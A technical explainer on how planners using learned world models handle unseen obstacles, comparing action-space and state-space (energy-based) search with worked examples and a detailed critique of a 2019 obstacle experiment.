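# How planners built on learned world models cope with obstacles absent from training, and how their robustness is measured

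## What is a novel-obstacle test of a learned world model?

A learned world model, or learned dynamics model, is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict the next state of an environment. A planner uses these predictions to search for a route to a goal. A novel-obstacle test adds a wall or other object that blocks movement and never appeared in the training data, then checks whether the system still reaches the goal.

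*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) traces planning with a predictive model to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers mostly wrote the equations of motion by hand. Learning the dynamics from data lets a model cover systems too complicated to write down, but its predictions then depend on what the data contained. If nothing in the data blocked the way, it is unclear what the model will predict at a wall.

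*Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Du, Lin and Mordatch, 2019) used a map of 2 by 2 units on which a point moves at most 0.05 units per step towards a goal, and added a large obstacle at test time that was absent from training. Suppose both coordinates run from −1 to 1, the start is at (−0.8, 0), the goal is at (0.8, 0), and the obstacle is a thin vertical wall, one unit long, centred on the map. (These positions are illustrative and are not those of the experiment.) The point needs 32 steps on the empty map and 38 with the wall, because the shortest path now goes around one end of the wall. *NovGrid* (2022), a grid-world test bed for sudden changes, calls this a barrier novelty, meaning a change that makes the best solutions longer while the task and the available actions stay the same.

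### States, actions, models and planners

The *state* describes the environment at the current step, which here is the point's position. An *action* is a displacement of length at most 0.05. The *transition function* $T$ gives the next state for each state and action. On the empty map, away from the edges, $T(s,a) = s + a$. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns at every step. Here it is the negative distance from the point to the goal, so it reaches its maximum of zero only at the goal.

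Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form as a Markov decision process, whose transition function $T$ returns a probability distribution over next states. They note that the planning literature usually minimises a *cost*, whereas reinforcement learning (learning from reward) maximises a reward. Reversing the sign converts one into the other.

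A world model is a learned stand-in for $T$. Moerland and colleagues define a model by reversible access, which means that a planner can return to a state any number of times and try a different action from it. For example, it can predict the result of a step to the right from (−0.8, 0), then go back to (−0.8, 0) and try a step upwards. The real point can only continue from wherever it has ended up. When the input is a camera image instead of a pair of coordinates, the model usually has two parts. An encoder compresses the image into a list of numbers (the latent state), and a predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and the action. Some world models predict the next state from the current state alone, and an inverse dynamics model then supplies the action that leads from one to the other.

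The planner proposes candidate plans, uses the model to predict or score where they lead, and keeps or improves those that score best. A common search method, MPPI, averages many randomly perturbed plans, giving more weight to the better ones. Most systems then use *model predictive control*: the agent executes the first part of the plan, observes the outcome and plans again. The length of that first part varies widely. The planner in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replans after every step by default, whereas the one in *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) executes all 25 steps of a plan before computing the next. On the 2 by 2 map, 25 steps could move the point 1.25 units, more than half the width of the map, without any correction.

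A trained *policy* selects actions without searching. It is a function from states to actions, fixed during training, that returns an action for the current state at test time. Moerland and colleagues call a policy a global solution, stored for the whole state space, and a plan a local solution, which covers the states around the current one and which the planner discards after use. A world model by itself does not select actions.

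### Why separate the dynamics from the policy?

Du and colleagues give the usual argument that learning a policy directly entangles knowledge of how the environment works with knowledge of what to do in it. They see this as a key reason why systems that learn this way adapt badly to new tasks. For example, a policy that has learned to reach (0.8, 0) on the empty map returns "step right" along the line from start to goal, but it doesn't predict what a step upwards would do. A world model predicts the result of either step, so if the goal moves to (0, −0.8), the planner needs only a new cost. Sobal and colleagues make the same point about their own system, in which the encoder and predictor stay the same when the task changes, and reversing the sign of the cost turns a place to reach into a place to avoid.

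A new wall is a different sort of change, and the argument does not carry over to it directly. Moerland and colleagues distinguish transfer to a new reward under the same dynamics from transfer to changed dynamics, and a wall $W$ changes the dynamics:

$$T_W(s,a) = \begin{cases} s + a & \text{if the step does not cross } W \\ s & \text{if it does.} \end{cases}$$

*Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) keeps dynamics and reward in separate modules, but a change in the dynamics still requires retraining the forward model.

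Adding a wall makes a perfect model of the empty map wrong only where a single step can cross the wall, which is within 0.05 units of either side. For a wall one unit long, these two strips cover about 0.1 of the map's 4 square units, or 2.5%. The model is still accurate everywhere else, and a planner could use it to find a detour, but the straight route to the goal passes through the strips.

The separation can also fail during training, in a way that has nothing to do with walls. Nam and colleagues consider data that come from some behaviour policy $\pi$. What such data show about the next state $s'$ is

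$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, da,$$

the outcome averaged over the actions that $\pi$ happens to take. Where $\pi$ nearly always takes the same action in a given state, a network can fit the data by predicting $T^{\pi}$ and ignoring its action input. If every recorded point had marched from left to right, the model might predict a move to the right whatever displacement the planner entered, and no detour would ever turn up in its predictions. Random exploration guards against this. Du and colleagues trained their models either on 100,000 transitions from random sampling or on data from the agent's own attempts, and the two sources need not cover the map equally well.

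### In what sense is a new wall out-of-distribution?

Test data are *out-of-distribution* when they contain values, or combinations of values, that are absent from the training data. Nam and colleagues define this precisely in terms of *support*, the set of values that occur in training. Marginal support is the set of values for each factor alone, and joint support is the set of combinations across factors. Suppose the training data held only upward moves in the left half of the map and only downward moves in the right half. An upward move in the right half would fall inside the marginal support but outside the joint support, because that place and that move both occur in training but never together. A step of length 0.2 would fall outside even the marginal support. Nam and colleagues test only new pairings and hold the transition function fixed.

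A wall that the model's input does not include fits neither description. If the input is a position and a displacement, and the training moves covered the whole map, then a step to the right from (−0.02, 0) closely resembles the training inputs. The wall changes only the correct prediction, so no check on the inputs could detect it.

For a model trained on images, how novel a test wall is depends on what the training images showed. If none of them showed a wall, the wall is an entirely new factor. If they showed walls elsewhere, the test wall may just be a familiar object in a new position or a new combination of positions. "Unseen obstacle" can describe any of these cases.

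### How a new wall can reach the planner

We can treat the layout of the map as a separate variable, the context $c$. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) sets up its tests as a contextual Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the state, the action and the context. Its test contexts are unseen in training and come from a different distribution than the training contexts. In the running example, the context is "no wall" throughout training and "wall" at test time.

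How the planner gets information about the obstacle matters because it determines which part of the system must handle the obstacle. Published tests do this in three ways. In some, someone specifies the obstacle as an extra cost or constraint. In others, the obstacle appears in the observation, and the model must predict its effect. In the rest, the obstacle stays unknown until the agent fails to move.

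An obstacle can be supplied to the planner as an added cost. Du and colleagues use an energy-based model, a network that gives likely transitions a low number, or energy, and unlikely ones a high number, and note that one can impose a constraint by adding another energy. In the running example, that energy would be large for any plan that touches the wall. *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018) does something similar for simulated driving, adding a cost map of potholes only at test time.

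In this setup, the world model needs no information about walls, but it must predict free movement accurately, because the penalty can register a collision only if the predicted path is close to the real one. Avoiding walls depends mostly on the planner. If the penalty is smaller than the added cost of a detour, the planner will still choose a path through the wall. If the wall is thinner than one step, two successive planned positions can lie on opposite sides of it without touching it, so the penalty must also apply to the movement between them.

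The planner also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose it scores a plan by the distance to the goal at the plan's end. With a short horizon, it brings the point up to the middle of the wall, 0.8 units from the goal. The point must then travel 10 steps to the end of the wall, where it is 0.94 units from the goal, and it only gets closer than 0.8 units on the 13th step. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead therefore never finds the way round, even with exact information about the wall. If the planner instead adds up the distances at every step, as Sobal and colleagues do, it must look about 18 steps ahead before the detour scores better than staying put.

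The feedback loop needs to do little more than correct drift, but someone must already have located the wall in the plan's coordinates.

The new obstacle may be visible in the observation. In one of the environments of Sobal and colleagues, the observation is a top-down image with one channel for the agent and one for the walls. In another, a maze, the test layouts differ from those in training. The WallRandom test in *DINO-WM* (2024) likewise places walls and doors in positions absent from training. The planning objective has no added term for walls, so the encoder has to preserve the wall in the latent state, and the predictor has to predict that the agent won't move when a wall blocks its way.

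A network can learn that walls stop movement only from data in which walls blocked something. Training on the empty map gives it no examples that link wall pixels to stopping. So in both of these tests the walls are in new places, but the model's training data already included walls. In Du and colleagues' particle environment, the observation contains only the position, so it would not show a wall.

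The search can stay the same, but it becomes a severe test of the model. If the model wrongly predicts a gap in the wall, the route through it is shorter than the detour around the wall, so the planner will tend to pick it. This is *model exploitation*, the choice of a plan because the model is wrong about it. Frequent replanning gives the model a fresh image each time, which helps if the prediction improves as the point gets closer to the wall, but not if the model ignores walls at every distance.

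In the NovGrid environments, as *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes them, the agent doesn't know when the change will happen and can't observe it directly, so it has to encounter the consequences. When a wall is hidden in this way, the only evidence of it is a mismatch between the predicted and actual positions. For example, if the point is at (−0.02, 0) and tries to step 0.05 to the right, the model predicts (0.03, 0), but the point stays at (−0.02, 0).

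The feedback loop therefore has to compare predicted states with actual ones. In Du and colleagues' online training procedure, execution stops when the two differ significantly. Stopping is not enough, because a planner that replans with the same information will return much the same plan and the robot will make no progress, as Faroni and Berenson (2024) note in *Online Adaptation of Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Inaccurate Models*.

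The planner has to change something after the collision. In *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*, Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020) leave the model unchanged and attach a high penalty to the move that failed. They argue against relying on model repair because it may be unclear which part of the model is wrong, fixing one part can make predictions worse elsewhere, and learning the true dynamics may take far more attempts than the task allows.

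How far to generalize from one failure is then a matter of judgement. Ruling out only the exact move that failed leaves the point free to try again from slightly higher up, but ruling out too much can block the actual route around the obstacle. The planner must also be able to move away from the goal for a while. *TAMPC* (2020), a controller for escaping traps in unfamiliar environments, has a separate recovery procedure for this and also keeps a running estimate of the model's error.

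An obstacle can change from one kind to another. Once a failed move carries a penalty, the next plan treats that stretch of wall as a supplied obstacle, although the agent had to hit the wall to find it. A visible obstacle also becomes a supplied one when a separate detector finds walls in an image and writes them into a cost map, and the world model then no longer has to predict what walls do.

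## How do planners with and without actions in the plan work?

State-action-conditioned planning searches over actions and uses the world model to compute the resulting states. State-conditioned planning searches over states. A model scores how likely each move from one state to the next is, and an inverse dynamics model then works out the actions. Both can use MPPI as their search method.

### Searching over actions

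Let $f(s,a)$ be the model's prediction of the next state. The planner rolls out a candidate action sequence $A = (a_1, \dots, a_H)$ from the current state $s_1$ by applying $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$ at each step. It then gives the rollout a cost $J(A)$, for example the distance between the last predicted state and the goal.

In MPPI, as described in *Sampling at Scale* (Jung, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026), the search starts from a nominal action sequence $u_1, \dots, u_H$ and makes $K$ noisy copies of it. In copy $k$, the action at step $t$ is $u_t$ plus Gaussian noise $\epsilon_t^{(k)}$ with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$.

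The planner rolls out each noisy sequence, computes its cost $J^{(k)}$, and converts the costs into weights that add up to one. It then moves the nominal sequence by the weighted average of the noise:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-J^{(k)}/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(-J^{(j)}/\lambda)}, \qquad u_t \leftarrow u_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \epsilon_t^{(k)}.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favours the best candidates. Suppose three candidates end 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 units from the goal. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their weights are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. With $\lambda = 1$, they are about 38%, 34% and 28%, close to a plain average.

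The cross-entropy method (CEM), the other common search, instead keeps only the best candidates and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them.

After executing the first action, the planner can start the next search from the rest of the plan, as *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) describes. This saves computation but ties each plan to the previous one. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, therefore draw under 1% of the samples around zero instead of around the old plan, so the search can recover when a strong disturbance has made the old plan useless.

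Williams and colleagues also enforce action limits inside the dynamics, by clamping each sampled action before the model receives it. A planner for the point on the 2 by 2 map would then never predict a step longer than 0.05 units. They note that too few samples can make local optima appear to exist. If none of the $K$ candidates goes around a wall, the weighted average includes no detour, however good the model is.

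### Searching over states

A state-conditioned model has to represent all the places the point might go next, because its input does not include the action. An ordinary network trained to minimise squared error would do this badly, since it would learn to predict the average step. If the training data contain random steps in every direction, that average is zero, so the network would predict that the point stays where it is.

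Du and colleagues use an energy-based model for this reason. The network assigns an energy $E_\theta(s,s')$ to each pair of successive states, and the energies define a probability distribution:

$$p_\theta(s' \mid s) = \frac{\exp(-E_\theta(s,s'))}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \int \exp(-E_\theta(s,s'))\, ds'.$$

A network could trivially give low energy to every observed transition by giving low energy to everything. Contrastive training prevents this by minimising the difference between two average energies,

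$$\overline{E}_{\text{data}}(\theta) - \overline{E}_{\text{model}}(\theta),$$

where $\overline{E}_{\text{data}}$ is the average over transitions from the data and $\overline{E}_{\text{model}}$ is the average over transitions sampled from the model itself. Minimising this lowers the energy of observed transitions and raises that of the model's own samples. (The sentence under the formula in the 2019 paper has both energies decreasing, which is a misprint.) The two terms come from maximum likelihood. The negative log-probability of a transition is its energy plus the logarithm of the normalising constant, and the gradient of that logarithm is minus the average gradient of the energy over the model's samples.

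In the running example, suppose the untrained network gives low energy to a jump of 0.2 units. The sampler will produce such jumps, but the data contain none, so training will raise their energy. Once the samples are distributed like the data, the two terms cancel on average and the energies stop changing.

To plan, Du and colleagues add up the energies of all the transitions and the squared distance of the last state from the goal $g$:

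$$J(s_2, \dots, s_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} E_\theta(s_t, s_{t+1}) + \lVert s_T - g \rVert^2.$$

This sum leaves out the constants $Z(s_t)$, which can differ from state to state. Leaving them out gives extra weight to plans that pass through states with a large $Z$. On the empty map, $Z$ should be roughly the same everywhere away from the edges, so leaving it out has little effect there.

MPPI now perturbs the states $s_2, \dots, s_T$ instead of the actions and weights each candidate by $\exp(-J)$. Independent shifts of around 0.05 units to each state would often put neighbouring states too far apart for a single step, giving nearly every candidate a high energy. Du and colleagues therefore generate perturbations that vary smoothly along the path, and leave its end free to move.

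The search returns a list of states, and the inverse dynamics model turns each neighbouring pair into an action. For the point, the action is the displacement $a_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$. The 2019 experiments mostly used the true inverse dynamics. On a simulated robot arm, Du and colleagues also tried a model fitted by recursive least squares and reported that it worked well too, as long as the inference of actions does not suffer from mode collapse.

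Inferring actions gets harder when the model skips time steps. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied models that predict one state for every block of five actions. On TwoRoom, a task where an agent moves between two rooms through a door, a network given only the states at the start and end of a block recovered the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, but predicted the individual actions no better than their mean.

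The order of those actions can matter near a wall. Suppose the point is at (−0.075, 0.475), just below the upper end of the wall, and the block is one step up and four steps right. If the step up comes first, the point clears the wall and finishes at (0.125, 0.525). If it comes last, the wall blocks three of the four steps to the right. On the empty map both orders lead to the same place, so a model given only the block's start and end points has no basis for distinguishing them.

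The two searches can also differ in size. For the point, a state and an action each have two coordinates. For the seven-jointed arm of Du and colleagues, an action is seven torques, while an observation holds the position and velocity of every joint and the location of the finger, or 17 numbers if the location has three coordinates. Sampling becomes less efficient as the search space grows, as Jung and colleagues note, so searching directly over states is most attractive when the state is small.

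### What a state-only model learns from its data

A state-only model is trained only on which state followed which, so it learns the average $T^{\pi}(s' \mid s)$ from the previous section, taken over the actions that could have come in between, where $\pi$ is the behaviour that produced the data. An action-conditioned model can collapse into this average when the data are too narrow, but a state-only model is trained to predict it. Even with unlimited data and perfect training, a state-only model learns a mixture of what is possible in the environment and what the data collector usually did.

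If the data come from random steps drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 0.05, the mixture is harmless because the model represents only which moves are possible. All reachable next positions are equally likely, so they have the same energy, and positions beyond the disc have a high energy.

Suppose that 90% of the recorded moves were steps to the right and 10% were steps up. An upward step then has an energy $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ higher than a step to the right. Climbing from the middle of the wall to its upper end takes ten upward steps, which adds 22 to the energy of the plan. The goal term is a squared distance, which cannot exceed 8 on a 2 by 2 map. No improvement in the final distance could therefore offset the energy added by these rare steps, although each one is physically possible. Steps down, which never appeared in the data, would add even more energy.

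An accurate action-conditioned model would not have this problem, because its prediction for an upward step does not depend on how often the data collector moved up. But it is harder to learn accurate predictions where one action dominates. Nam and colleagues tested several action-conditioned models by holding the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others, and measuring how much the prediction changed. The change was smaller in regions where the expert's behaviour was strongly constrained, both in TwoRoom, where the expert heads for the passage between the rooms, and in three manipulation tasks. They note that a small change does not necessarily mean the prediction is wrong. Still, the result suggests that the same bias can partly affect action-conditioned models, though in their case it comes from imperfect learning rather than from the training target.

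Leaving out the actions lets a planner reuse its model of state transitions with a different set of actions, Du and colleagues argue. For example, a point controlled by displacements and another controlled by heading and speed can share the energy function and need only different inverse dynamics. The model can also be trained on recordings without action labels. But sharing the model works only if both points can make the same moves. If the new point can travel only 0.02 units per step, the old model will give low energy to steps that the point cannot take.

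The average also doesn't separate the effects of actions from chance. Suppose a gust of wind occasionally pushed the point upwards during data collection. The state-only model would treat upward moves as likely, and the planner could choose a route that depends on gusts. An action-conditioned model that predicts a distribution over next states would show that no action reliably causes the upward move.

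### Model exploitation

Any search favours plans that score well under the model, and Tian and colleagues point out that some of these score well only because the model's predictions are too optimistic. Searching harder can therefore make model exploitation worse.

For example, suppose every candidate has a true cost of 0.5, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 100 predicted costs will be about 0.25, and the lowest of 1,000 will be about 0.18. The longer search finds a lower predicted cost only because it finds a larger error. In a real problem, some candidates are better than others, so searching helps up to a point. Whether further searching helps depends on how large the real differences are relative to the errors.

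Tian and colleagues tested DINO-WM, whose released version plans with CEM, on a wall-navigation task. The search drew 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations, and they executed the current plan in the simulator after every iteration. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The search had solved 122 of the problems at some iteration, but the final plan, after 30 iterations, failed on 64 of them. With MPPI, the final plan failed on a larger share of such problems, 75 of 111.

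Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The wall task is a somewhat special case, because the plans exploited position labels in the released data that disagreed with the images. The wall is also part of the ordinary task, so the result is evidence about exploitation in general rather than about obstacles absent from training.

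*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. It measured the gap between the true and predicted distance to the goal on 50 unseen trajectories in PointMaze, a maze task. The gap grew when the planner improved its actions by following the model's gradients, but there was practically none with CEM. However, Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost no problems in PointMaze with DINO-WM. The two results are consistent if susceptibility depends on the task and the model as well as on the search.

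The usual explanation is that an action search doesn't keep the plan close to the training data unless someone adds a term that does. An action-conditioned network returns a prediction for any action, however strange, and the errors accumulate as the rollout moves into unfamiliar states. Du and colleagues argue that searching over states limits this problem. An energy-based model scores each transition by its resemblance to observed ones, so a plan scores worse as it departs from the data.

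This argument is plausible but has limits. The planner minimises a learned energy function, so it tends to select transitions whose energy is too low, just as an action search tends to select rollouts whose cost is too low. Du and colleagues report that their model gives arbitrary energies to transitions in unexplored areas, and that these are sometimes low. They present this as an advantage because it leads the agent to explore during training. For an agent that has to reach a goal reliably, the same plans would exploit the model's errors. Online training gradually corrects these errors by raising the energy of planned transitions that did not occur, but this correction stops when training stops.

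A plan can also resemble the training data and still fail. A simple defence for an action search is to limit each action to the range found in training. When Tian and colleagues did this, the share of solved problems that the final plan lost fell from 52% to 37% on the wall task, but stayed at 16% in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In the cube task, almost all the actions had already been in range, and the model mispredicted their combined effect. The final states predicted for the failing plans also looked realistic. In the cube task, 95% of them were as close to the training data as a real image would be. An energy function that scores whole transitions checks more than individual actions or final states, but it could still give a good score to a plan whose transitions are each familiar but do not work together, for example because the state omits something that matters.

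### Transitions that no action can produce

The risk of planning impossible moves mainly affects state search. In an action search, each predicted state follows from an action the agent can try, so the rollout is feasible if the model is correct. In a state search, the planner places the states freely, and only the energy discourages impossible moves between them.

Suppose the planner must cross the 1.6 units from start to goal in 25 transitions. With steps of at most 0.05, the point can cover 1.25 units, so it ends 0.35 short and the goal term is about 0.12. The planner could instead space the states evenly all the way to the goal, 0.064 units apart. Each of these transitions is impossible, but if the network gives each an energy less than 0.0049 above that of a legal step, the impossible plan has the lower total. A smooth network might well assign such low energies just beyond the boundary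 of the data.

The inverse dynamics model would then return displacements of 0.064, and the environment would have to reject them or shorten them to 0.05. If it shortened them, the point would fall 0.014 units further behind the plan at every step. The planner can avoid this failure by allowing more transitions or by checking the step length directly. Avoiding it is harder for the robot arm, where the planned positions must also agree with the planned velocities, and the motors must be strong enough to produce the change.

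Older methods for autonomous driving had a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues describe systems that plan a path first and then use a separate controller to follow it, which the vehicle may be unable to do at speed. They add that a path planner limited to a known safe region can also rule out an aggressive manoeuvre that the vehicle could have performed.

Some planners combine the two searches. GRASP, one of the solvers in the platform of Maes and colleagues, optimises the actions and a set of intermediate "virtual" states together. It starts with the virtual states on a straight line from start to goal and penalises differences between each virtual state and the state the model predicts from the previous one. From time to time it also refines the actions with an ordinary rollout. The virtual states can therefore be impossible during the search, but GRASP returns a sequence of actions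 as its plan.

### Both planners at the wall

Now suppose that both models were trained accurately on random moves over the empty map and have no information about the wall. With 32 steps available, the action planner finds that 32 steps of (0.05, 0) lead exactly to the goal. The state planner finds 33 states, including the start, spaced 0.05 apart on the same line. Every transition has low energy, and the goal term is zero. The inverse dynamics model converts each transition into (0.05, 0), so the two planners issue the same 32 commands. About halfway through, the point reaches the wall and stops, 0.8 units from the goal.

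The energy does not keep a plan from crossing the wall, because a step across the wall's position looks just like thousands of steps in the training data. If one planner does better than the other in a test with this wall, the difference must have a cause other than knowledge of the wall.

It could come from the variety of the plans. With exactly 32 steps, only the straight line reaches the goal. With more steps there is slack, and if the total length of the steps is $L$, a plan can stray from the line at the middle of the map by up to

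$$\sqrt{(L/2)^2 - 0.8^2}.$$

This comes to 0.51 units for 38 steps and 0.6 units for 40, and the wall ends at 0.5. In Du and colleagues' experiments, planning with more steps likewise produced a wider envelope of paths. With 40 steps, a route around the wall and a route through it can have the same energy and the same final distance, so the planner may choose the working route by chance. But an action planner that scores only the final distance has the same tie.

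Whether the search produces wide detours matters more. If every step is drawn at random from the disc and the path has to end at the goal, the middle of a 60-step path typically strays by only about 0.1 units, far less than the 0.5 needed. Smooth noise can shift the whole middle of a path at once, so it produces detours much more readily. A state planner with smooth noise could therefore beat an action planner with independent noise for reasons unrelated to the models. An action planner can also use correlated noise, as one of the CEM variants in the platform of Maes and colleagues does.

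Averaging the paths can cancel their variety. A path that passes above the wall and its mirror image below have equal scores, so MPPI gives them equal weights, and their average is the straight line through the wall. Averaging actions gives the same result as averaging states, because on the empty map the model adds up the displacements.

Replanning with an unchanged model doesn't help either planner much, for the reason given in the previous section. Starting the search from the unexecuted part of the old plan makes it even more likely to return the same answer. Random variation between searches might occasionally move the point along the wall, but not dependably.

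Adding the same penalty for touching the wall to both objectives gives both planners the missing information. Searching over states may then have an advantage, because it can bend the path around the wall one part at a time. Moving the middle states upwards leaves the start and end of the path in place. In the action search, tilting the first ten actions upwards by 0.02 units each shifts every later state up by 0.2, so the plan misses the goal unless later actions compensate. The search therefore has to find the climb and the matching descent together.

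## What did the 2019 test with an unseen obstacle find?

Du and colleagues first claimed, in their abstract, that a planner copes better with unseen obstacles when it searches over states alone. They support this with one comparison. In the particle task, with the large obstacle on the 2 by 2 map, the state planner scored −61.94 and the action planner scored −81.24.

These scores are returns, meaning sums of the rewards over an episode. Each reward is the negative distance to the goal, so a score closer to zero is better. (The paper calls the scores rewards, but no two places on the map are more than 2.83 units apart, so a single step could not produce −61.94.)

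The state planner used an energy-based model and the true inverse dynamics. The action planner used a deterministic feed-forward network, which predicts one next state for each state and action. The two networks had the same architecture, and both planners searched with MPPI. The action planner scored each candidate plan by the distance between its last predicted state and the goal.

### How do the planners compare without the new obstacle?

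Du and colleagues also tested both planners on the empty map and in a maze whose walls were present during training. They trained the models either in advance on random transitions or online as the agent acted.

| Task | Training | State planner (energy-based) | Action planner (feed-forward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle, no obstacle | In advance | −5.14 | −6.11 |
| Particle, no obstacle | Online | −20.38 | −850.67 |
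| Maze | In advance | −72.07 | −65.06 |
| Particle, added obstacle | Not stated | −61.94 | −81.24 |

With training in advance, the state planner's return was already 0.97 higher than the action planner's on the empty map, and it was 19.30 higher with the obstacle. Both planners did far worse with the obstacle. The loss (the return with its sign reversed) grew about 12.1-fold for the state planner and about 13.3-fold for the action planner. If the action planner's loss had also grown 12.1-fold, it would have scored about −73.6. By this estimate, about 60% of the gap in the obstacle test is the action planner's existing disadvantage scaled up. The calculation is only an illustration, because the paper does not say that the two tests used the same starts and goals.

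In the maze, the action planner did better, with a loss about 10% smaller. Du and colleagues summarize the tests with training in advance by saying the energy-based model did slightly better, but that is not true of the maze. The maze result counts against the broader idea that leaving out the actions generally helps a planner get around walls. It does not contradict Du and colleagues' claim about unseen obstacles, because both models could learn from moves that the maze walls had blocked.

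The largest difference in the table comes from online training, and it probably has little to do with obstacles or how the planners search. Successive transitions in online data are similar, which can destabilise a network's training. To test this on a simulated Sawyer robot arm, Du and colleagues trained both models on the same stored data, first shuffled and then in sequence, with every item repeated 100 times. The state planner's score fell from −4438 to −5114, while the action planner's fell from −5041 to −12838. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of model, saying the energy-based model is more robust to correlated data.

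### Did either planner get around the obstacle?

The paper gives no success rate for the obstacle test, so the returns are the only evidence, and they are hard to interpret. In the running example, the return is −24.8 for the straight route on the empty map and about −31.5 for the best route around the wall, a 27% larger loss. The losses in the experiment grew more than 12-fold, so an efficient detour between the same starts and goals is unlikely to explain the increase. The obstacle may have delayed the point for a long time, or the obstacle test may have used longer routes.

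The state planner scored −5.14 on the empty map, so the starts must have been, on average, no more than about 0.75 units from the goals. A point that starts 0.75 units away and goes straight to the goal at full speed has a return of −5.25.

If the obstacle test used similar starts, a point that never moved would score −61.94 after about 83 steps. But if the start and goal were 2.5 units apart, nearly corner to corner, a point with nothing in its way would score −61.25. So a score near −62 could mean complete failure on a short route or an almost perfect run on a long one.

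The length of the episodes would help to decide between these readings, but the paper does not give it for the obstacle test. The online score of −850.67 is a clue, because even a point that stayed 2.83 units from the goal would need 301 steps to lose that much. If the obstacle test also ran for 301 steps, the state planner's average distance from the goal was only 0.21 units and the action planner's was 0.27, so the point can't have been stuck far from the goal in every episode.

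A mixture of successes and failures would fit these numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful episode has a loss of 10 and a failed one has a loss of about 150, because the point stays 0.5 units from the goal for all 301 steps. The state planner would then have failed in 37% of episodes and the action planner in 51%. In a test of 20 episodes, the difference would be about three failures, so the gap between the two scores could come from only a few episodes.

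Du and colleagues report that their energy-based planner and PPO, a method that trains a policy directly, both reached the goal on the robot arm despite very different returns. The energy-based planner, trained online, scored −3782, while PPO scored about −1000 with 50 to 100 times more experience. The energy-based planner moved the arm more slowly.

### What the paper leaves unstated

The 2019 paper describes the obstacle test in a single sentence. The most important detail it omits is whether either planner was told about the obstacle. Neither could observe it, because the observation contains only the point's position. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes adding energies for obstacle constraints to an energy for robot trajectories, and the 2019 method allows the same. The 2019 test may therefore have used an obstacle penalty, but the fact that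 the method allows one isn't evidence that it did.

The meaning of the result depends on which planners received the penalty. If both received the same one, the test compared how well they search for a route around a known obstacle. If only the state planner received it, the comparison was unfair. If neither did, the test was like the running example, where both planners head straight for the wall. Only this case tests whether a planner can cope with an obstacle it has no information about.

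It is also unclear whether the models in the obstacle test were trained in advance. The action model probably was, because it scored −850.67 on the empty map after online training, and adding an obstacle is unlikely to have raised its score to −81.24. The energy-based model could have been trained in advance or online, since its score of −61.94 with the obstacle is worse than both of its scores on the empty map. If the two models were trained differently, the comparison between them would be confounded.

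If the energy-based model kept learning during the test, a few collisions could have taught it where the obstacle was. The phrase "at test time" suggests that training had stopped, but the paper does not state this explicitly.

The number of trials and the spread of their scores are missing too, so a reader can't tell whether a gap of 19.30 is larger than the variation between runs. Du and colleagues did use four random seeds in an experiment on how quickly the robot arm explores its surroundings.

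Some of these questions may be answerable from the code. Du and Mordatch's slides, *Implicit Generation and Generalization with Energy Based Models*, list a public repository for the trajectory experiments, and Du's publication page also links to code for the paper. The test script would show whether the objective included an obstacle penalty, and rerunning it with several seeds would give the missing spread in the results. Du's MIT master's thesis, *Online optimization with energy based models* (2020), also covers planning with energy-based models.

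### What differed besides the actions?

Even with complete reporting, the test could not isolate the effect of leaving out the actions, because the two planners differed in several other ways.

One difference between the planners was that the state planner used an energy-based model and the action planner used a feed-forward network, but neither type of model is tied to one type of planning. Dai and Du describe an energy-based world model whose input includes the action. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2020), presented at the same conference as the 2019 paper, proposed planning actions with a learned dynamics model and using energy estimates of state transitions to regularise the plan. Comparing the state planner with either of these action-based approaches would have been more informative. If the action planner had matched the state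 planner's −61.94, the advantage would have come from the energies rather than from leaving out the actions.

The models also differed in that the action model was deterministic and the state-only model was stochastic. This should not handicap the action model for the particle, because the state and action fully determine the next position. The effect of this difference is hard to isolate, though, because a state-only model has to be stochastic to be of much use for planning.

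The search noise may also have differed. Du and colleagues smoothed the noise in the state search but don't say whether they did so in the action search. Such a difference alone could affect the result of a test with a large obstacle, because smooth noise produces wide detours more readily.

The state planner used the true inverse dynamics, an advantage the action planner did not have. The advantage is probably small in open space, because a network could easily learn how a displacement moves the point. It is less clear what the function did at the obstacle. No action can move the point straight through the obstacle, so the true inverse dynamics is undefined for a planned move that crosses it.

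Du and colleagues tested how much the state planner depended on the true inverse dynamics by replacing them with a learned function on the Sawyer arm. They learned the function with recursive least squares, which updates a simple fitted relationship as new data arrive. With it, the state planner scored −4694, well ahead of the action planner's online scores of −9360 with a fixed goal and −11942 with varying goals. This suggests that the state planner's large lead on the arm did not depend on access to the true inverse dynamics.

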